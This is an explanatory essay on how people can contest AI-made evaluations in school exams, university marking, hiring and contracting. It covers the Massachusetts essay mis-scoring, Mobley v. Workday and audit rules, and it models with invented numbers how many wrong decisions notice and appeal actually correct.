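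In 2025 an AI system mis-scored about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's school tests because of a temporary technical fault, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state said this affected one or two students in each of 145 districts on average, although 1,400 essays would be nearly ten per district. The same article reports that a teacher in Lowell noticed odd scores in mid-July while reading preliminary results that the state sends to districts for checking. Two essays seemed to be off by a point or two, and she thought a third, which had scored zero out of seven, deserved six. The testing contractor then rescored the affected essays, and the problem was resolved in early August.

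The state already had a safeguard. *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*, a page by the state education department (DESE), explains that in grades 3 to 8 a computer scores each essay first and trained people check 10% of them. In grade 10, a computer and a person each score every essay. If people checked a random tenth of all 750,000 essays, about 140 of the 75,000 they saw would have faulty scores, or fewer than one in 500. Checkers and computers probably disagree more often than that for ordinary reasons, so a small fault could easily go unnoticed. Because the fault was temporary, sorting the disagreements by date might have exposed it.

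Texas students can ask for a rescore, but the state has also corrected scores that nobody had challenged. The Texas Tribune reports that content experts rescored typed short answers as part of an annual review, which led to new scores in 11 districts. Nine schools and five districts got a higher state rating as a result. According to the education agency, the automated engine had scored none of the answers whose scores changed. The case is evidence that scoring mistakes don't always come from the AI, and good evidence for regular checks that don't depend on a parent or teacher suspecting an error.

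### University marks

University students have complained about lecturers who marked with AI on their own initiative. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that a student at Southern New Hampshire University got an A minus for an anthropology essay and found a conversation with ChatGPT among the professor's comments, including the marking criteria and a request for nice feedback. When the student complained, the professor said that she had read the essays and used ChatGPT as a guide, which the university allowed. The newspaper also reported that Northeastern University refused to refund more than $8,000 in fees to a student who had found signs of ChatGPT in a lecturer's teaching materials.

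The first student had standing and a good piece of evidence, but she complained that a chatbot had judged her, which the university's rules did not treat as a fault. She had found out only because the professor pasted in too much.

Students in England and Wales face another obstacle, because the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, which hears their complaints against universities, cannot overturn academic judgement. That limit makes sense when a historian has marked a history essay. But if a lecturer adopted a chatbot's mark without reading the essay, the student could argue that there was no academic judgement to protect. She could rarely prove that the lecturer had not read the essay unless she could see the record of the marking.

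### The case for a right to contest

The American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people should have a legal right to challenge decisions that AI makes about them. They observed that American proposals for regulating AI concentrated on preventing harm in advance and governing whole systems. They wanted to add an individual right modelled on due process, the legal tradition behind *Goldberg* and *Mathews*. An audit might show that a system is right 95% of the time, but it doesn't give a person in the other 5% a way to challenge the decision.

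Kaminski and Urban classified ways of contesting a decision along two scales. One runs from precise rules to open-ended standards. The other runs from systems that guarantee only a procedure to those that also set out what a successful complainant is entitled to. Article 22 of the GDPR is near the open-ended and procedural ends, because it lets people contest an automated decision but does not specify the grounds, the deadline or who hears the challenge. England's exam reviews have fixed deadlines and a list of errors, and boards must correct any error they find.

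For evaluators that judge thousands of people, the English kind of right, with its precise rules, seems more useful. An employer could claim to meet an open-ended duty by having a manager glance at the file and confirm the rejection, and the applicant would struggle to show that this wasn't enough. But precise rules can exclude complaints that their drafters did not foresee. A pupil whose essay a machine had misread would have trouble fitting her case under JCQ's headings, which were written for human markers. A sensible compromise would fix the deadlines and the reviewer's powers in detail but let people complain about any error that could have changed the result.

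### People who never appeal

The main objection to relying on appeals is that they favour the confident and the well-off. Maya has to suspect a mistake, persuade her school and perhaps worry about the fee. About three-quarters of challenged grades don't change, so a school can expect to pay for most of the requests it backs. Another pupil with the same undeserved 3 may assume the examiner was right, or attend a school that can't afford to risk the fee.

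Free appeals would remove the most obvious barrier. They would also add to the 493,000 reviews that English schools requested in 2025, and the extra requests would probably be less likely to succeed. A cheaper first step would be to give every pupil her marked script automatically, so that she could decide whether to ask for a review. Neither measure would help someone who never thinks of challenging an official result.

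In automatic referral, the evaluator sends certain cases to a person without waiting for the student to ask, as Texas does when its engine flags an answer as odd or borderline. An exam board could do the same for scripts near a grade boundary, as long as it included those just above as well as those just below. Otherwise it would only raise grades. Referral can miss cases, though, because it catches only those the system flags. Williamson notes that LLMs' confidence in their own answers is often a poor guide to whether they are right, so a board shouldn't let the model alone decide which scripts a person sees.

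Sampling can find mistakes that the student has not noticed and the system has not flagged. Examiners mark a random selection of scripts without seeing the AI's marks, and the board compares the two sets of marks. This would also reveal unfairness that no individual could detect. Williamson cites a study in which an LLM's essay scores differed from human ones by different amounts for different racial and ethnic groups. A student who lost a mark that way would see a plausible score and have no apparent reason to appeal.

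These measures do much more for people who don't appeal if the board applies each correction to everyone it affects. This is difficult with human marking, because an examiner's lapse on Maya's essay is weak evidence about the marking of anyone else's. If software made the mistake and the board can describe it, Maya's appeal could also lead the board to correct the grade of a pupil who never asked. The board would have to agree in advance to look for other cases, and keep the scripts and the version of the model so that it could find them. Complaints would still be needed, because a modest random sample may contain few examples of a fault as rare as the one in Massachusetts, while a teacher who sees a zero on a good essay can tell at once that something went wrong.

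## How much protection notice and appeal give together

Notice and appeal correct a wrong result only if the submitter gets through four steps. She has to know that the evaluator used AI, suspect an error, decide to appeal, and win. The share of wrong results corrected is therefore:

chance of knowing × chance of suspecting × chance of appealing × chance of winning

Each probability after the first covers only people who passed the earlier steps, so the probability of appealing is the probability that someone who suspects an error appeals.

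Suppose, using invented numbers, that an employer's software rejects 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of those 1,000, 90% know about the software (900), 20% of those suspect a mistake (180), 10% of those appeal (18), and 40% of the appeals succeed (about 7). If the employer also gives reasons, and these raise the share who suspect a mistake to 60%, about 22 appeals succeed. If a person reviews every rejection without waiting for an appeal, and catches mistakes as reliably as the appeals do, the employer corrects 400.

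| Change to the example | Wrong rejections corrected |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Every applicant knows about the software | 8 |
| Every appeal by a wrongly rejected applicant succeeds | 18 |
| Reasons raise the chance of suspecting a mistake to 60% | 22 |
| Everyone who knows about the software suspects a mistake | 36 |
| Everyone who suspects a mistake appeals | 72 |
| A person re-evaluates every rejection | 400 |

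Perfect notice would add less than one correction in this example, which already assumes that notice reaches nearly everyone. In New York, few employers seem to post notices, so the weakest step may be people finding out that AI is being used.

### What the numbers hide

The formula exaggerates the importance of knowing about the AI. The cleaning firm in the earlier example could dispute an invented weakness in its bid without knowing whether a person or a machine made the mistake. If applicants who don't know about the software are as likely to suspect an error as those who do, and can appeal, the employer corrects 8 rejections without giving notice. Notice increases the number of corrections only if it makes people more suspicious, or if only AI decisions qualify for human review, as in the UK.

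The 40% success rate among people who appeal may not hold for everyone else. Someone who appeals can usually point to a specific problem, such as a degree that the software missed, which makes the error easier for a reviewer to find. Even if a reviewer working through 10,000 files caught only 15% of the mistakes, she would correct 150, about twenty times as many as the appeals do.

She would also make mistakes. If she wrongly overturned 5% of the 9,000 correct rejections, 450 unsuitable applicants would go through alongside the 400 suitable ones. The employer has a fixed number of jobs, so the unsuitable applicants would make it harder for the suitable ones to get hired. Appeals cause less of this damage because they reopen fewer files.

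Averages also don't show who benefits. Suppose that in the more confident half of the 1,000 applicants, 30% suspect a mistake and 18% of those appeal, while in the less confident half the figures are 10% and 2%. The averages are still 20% and 10%. The employer now corrects about 10 rejections, but on average fewer than one of them is from the less confident half.

### The weakest step in each setting

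| Setting | Strongest step | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Suspecting an error, because authors can read their reviews | Winning, because authors have little recourse after a decision |
| Grants | Suspecting an error, where the funder sends comments | Appealing, because some funders accept no appeals |
| Hiring | None | Suspecting an error, because employers rarely explain a rejection, though few offer an appeal either |
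| Exams | Suspecting an error, because schools can get the marked script | Appealing, because schools challenge fewer than one grade in twenty |
| Public contracts | Suspecting an error, because the buyer has to give reasons | Winning, because an American firm must show that the error could have cost it the contract |

The same reform can therefore do a lot in one setting and nothing in another. Giving better reasons would not correct any decisions at a funder that refuses all appeals, because the chance of a successful appeal there is zero. An employer would have to introduce reasons and an appeal together for either to correct much. In peer review, authors also have trouble finding out about private AI use, because reviewers can hide it.

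### What a count of corrections leaves out

If an employer only has to reopen a file after each successful appeal, seven successful appeals give it little reason to improve its software. It has much more reason to do so if one successful appeal obliges it to check other cases for the same fault.

Notice and appeal are much better at revealing that a fault exists than at correcting individual results. Each wrongly rejected applicant in the example has a 0.72% chance of a successful appeal. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the 1,000 succeeds is above 99.9%. For a fault that affects 100 people it is about 51%, and for one that affects ten people it is 7%. A national exam board could therefore expect to hear about most widespread faults, but a small employer could not. Somebody also has to recognise that the successful appeal reveals a fault in the software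 rather than an isolated error.

The count also leaves out the 9,000 people whom the software rejected correctly. They have no mistake to appeal, but the employer owes them notice too if it is wrong to let people believe that a human judged them when none did. That is a good reason to give notice, but it doesn't show that notice protects anyone from a mistake.

### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants are particularly unlikely to detect discrimination on their own, because a single rejection rarely reveals it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has a finance degree and suffers from anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's personnel software. Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and that all of them rejected him.

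He is claiming disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. He has to show the disparity and prove that a specific practice caused it, but he doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

Mobley's record is a reason for suspicion, but proving discrimination requires data on thousands of other applicants. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. At those odds, fewer than one applicant in 2,000 would fail a hundred times in a row by chance. But if the jobs Mobley wanted went to only 2% of applicants, 13% of people who applied a hundred times would get no offers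 even without discrimination.

Mobley could suspect AI without being told. Job links took him to a Workday page, where he had to create an account, so he knew whose system he was using. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin thought rejections in the middle of the night made it plausible that software had made the decision. She was ruling on whether the case could proceed, so she had to assume his allegations were true. Speed is good evidence of automation but weaker evidence of AI, because a fixed rule that rejects anyone without a driving licence works just as quickly.

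Workday argued that it only supplied software. American discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, and Lin ruled that a supplier can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. She had asked Workday's lawyer about a supplier that knowingly sells unsuspecting customers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. If suppliers could not be agents, apparently nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday itself intended to discriminate and that it was an employment agency.

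### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the age claim to proceed for now as a collective action, in which people in a similar position can join one lawsuit. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened without recommending them. The employer must also have received that result, or the software must have rejected the applicant automatically. One of the tools rates how well an applicant's skills match the job. A "low" rating could count, and the court left the parties to work out whether any rating below "strong" would.

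Members don't have to show that they were qualified for the jobs, because the injury is losing the chance to compete on equal terms. The case can therefore protect people whom an appeal would never help. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its system in the period, and that hundreds of millions of people might join. The court replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

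The order was an early and fairly easy win for the plaintiffs. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes it as the first of two steps, after which employers typically ask the court to break up the collective. The order immediately let the plaintiffs send notices. People had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs (2026), and more than 15,000 did. This route had its own version of the four steps, since people had to receive the notice, recognise themselves in it and act. If a million people were eligible, 15,000 would be 1.5% of them.

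Several rulings followed in 2026:

- On 14 January, Lin criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers, who had asked for six more months a week before a deadline. She said the evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.
- On 6 March she held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts elsewhere had taken the opposite view.
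- On 29 May a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data.
- On 22 June, Lin let the claims under California law continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that under that law Workday is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable too.
- In early July, Law360 reported that Workday could not appeal immediately against the March ruling.

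The plaintiffs asked on 14 September to turn the case into a class action over race, sex, age and disability. A class action normally covers everyone who fits the definition unless they opt out, while people have to opt in to a collective action, so the class claims could do the most for people who take no action. On 10 November, Workday opposed the request and asked the court to break up the age collective. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

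Workday's main argument is that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the filings. It also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This similarity means little because most applications end in rejection or silence anywhere, though similar rejection rates in the two groups would be strong evidence.

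The argument about who was scored is more serious, and the plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data to answer it. The magistrate judge found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, while some customers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. A specific notice could have prevented much of this dispute. If each employer had told rejected applicants that Workday's software had rated them "low", they would have known they belonged in the case and had evidence of it. Colorado's rejection notices, which start in 2027, will have to describe the software's role and could provide this kind of evidence.

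### Safeguards that ask nothing of the submitter

An independent audit can find a pattern that no individual can see. New York City's Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If the software passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law requires these figures only for sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit wouldn't have to reveal the age discrimination that Mobley alleges. The law also sets no minimum ratio. The ratio doesn't measure accuracy either, since software could wrongly reject a tenth of the good candidates in every group and still score 1.

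Enforcement has been as weak for audits as for notices, although employers can face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

The evidence is better for audits that outsiders carry out and publish. In 2018 researchers published error rates for three companies' software that guessed people's sex from photographs of their faces. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the software for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by about 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for these women. Naming products seems to put pressure on their makers, though the companies might have improved anyway, and face recognition is easier to test than hiring because everyone agrees on the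 right answer.

Sampled double marking has a longer record. English exam boards plant scripts in examiners' online queues that senior examiners have already marked, and they can stop examiners whose marks differ too much. In 2018, Ofqual used data from these checks to estimate how often candidates would get the grade that the senior examiners' marks implied. The figure was about 96% for a maths qualification but 52% for A level English language and literature. Some of the other grades were also defensible, since good examiners disagree about essays, but the appeal figures alone could not have shown how large the gap between the two subjects was.

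In the hiring example, the employer could have a reviewer re-evaluate a random 200 of the 10,000 rejections. About 20 would be wrong, and at a 40% success rate the reviewer would catch 8 of them and raise some false alarms, which a second reviewer could check. That is more errors than all the appeals would catch, for a fiftieth of the work of re-evaluating everyone. But this would correct only the rejections in the sample, so the employer would still have to find the cause of the errors and reopen the other files.

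Testing before use could prevent mistakes instead of correcting them, but applicants may never see the results. The May 2026 ruling treated Workday's bias tests as confidential legal advice because its lawyers had selected the data and the tests were meant to help them advise the company. The judge held that Workday did not have to reveal the tests just because it had published a fact sheet saying that it tests for bias. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to run such tests under their lawyers' direction so that the results stay protected.

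There is a reasonable case for keeping test results confidential, since a company that expects to hand them to opponents might prefer not to test. But confidentiality also lets a supplier advertise its tests without showing whether the software passed. A regulator could require a separate test and publish the result. Even an honest test before release can miss problems that appear later, because each Workday customer configures the features for itself.

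Making suppliers liable gives them a reason to test properly and act on what they find. A supplier can also fix a fault for all its customers at once, which no single employer can do. According to Mills, a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 instead applies to employers, and stops them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

It is too early to tell whether such liability works. Mobley's case has not reached trial after nearly four years. Such liability also depends on someone suing, and the federal government is now less likely to help. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US workplace discrimination law, backed Mobley earlier in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In September 2025, after an order from President Trump, the commission told staff to close all its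 disparate impact investigations.

### Who does the work

Defenders of notice and appeal can point out that submitters know things nobody else does. In the earlier example, only the cleaning firm knew that its bid had contained a table of relief staff. An auditor looking at overall scores would not have noticed the mistake, and a second marker reading the same converted text would have repeated it. Individual rights also survive when a regulator loses interest, as regulators in New York and the federal government apparently have. And where appeals are easy to use, as in England's exams, they correct many results, even if some people with wrong grades never appeal.

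Critics can reply that the evaluator chose the software, keeps the savings and holds the records, yet relies on submitters to find its mistakes without pay. In the invented example, 9,000 rejected applicants know about the software. If each spent five minutes reading the notice, they would spend 750 hours in total, none of which appears in the employer's budget. That is about 100 hours for each rejection corrected. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on every rejected application would need about 1,700 hours, or roughly four hours for each correction.

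Relying on appeals also makes an evaluator's record look better than it is. The employer could truthfully announce that appeals had exposed mistakes in only 7 of its 10,000 rejections, when 1,000 were wrong. This figure would look even better if the employer made it harder to appeal.

The critics seem right about any evaluator that relies on notice and appeal alone, but abolishing appeals would only remove the corrections submitters do get. A better response is to require evaluators to publish an error rate from a random sample alongside their appeal figures. If an employer's sample suggested that 1,000 rejections were wrong and appeals had corrected 7, the employer would have to explain what it was doing about the other 993.
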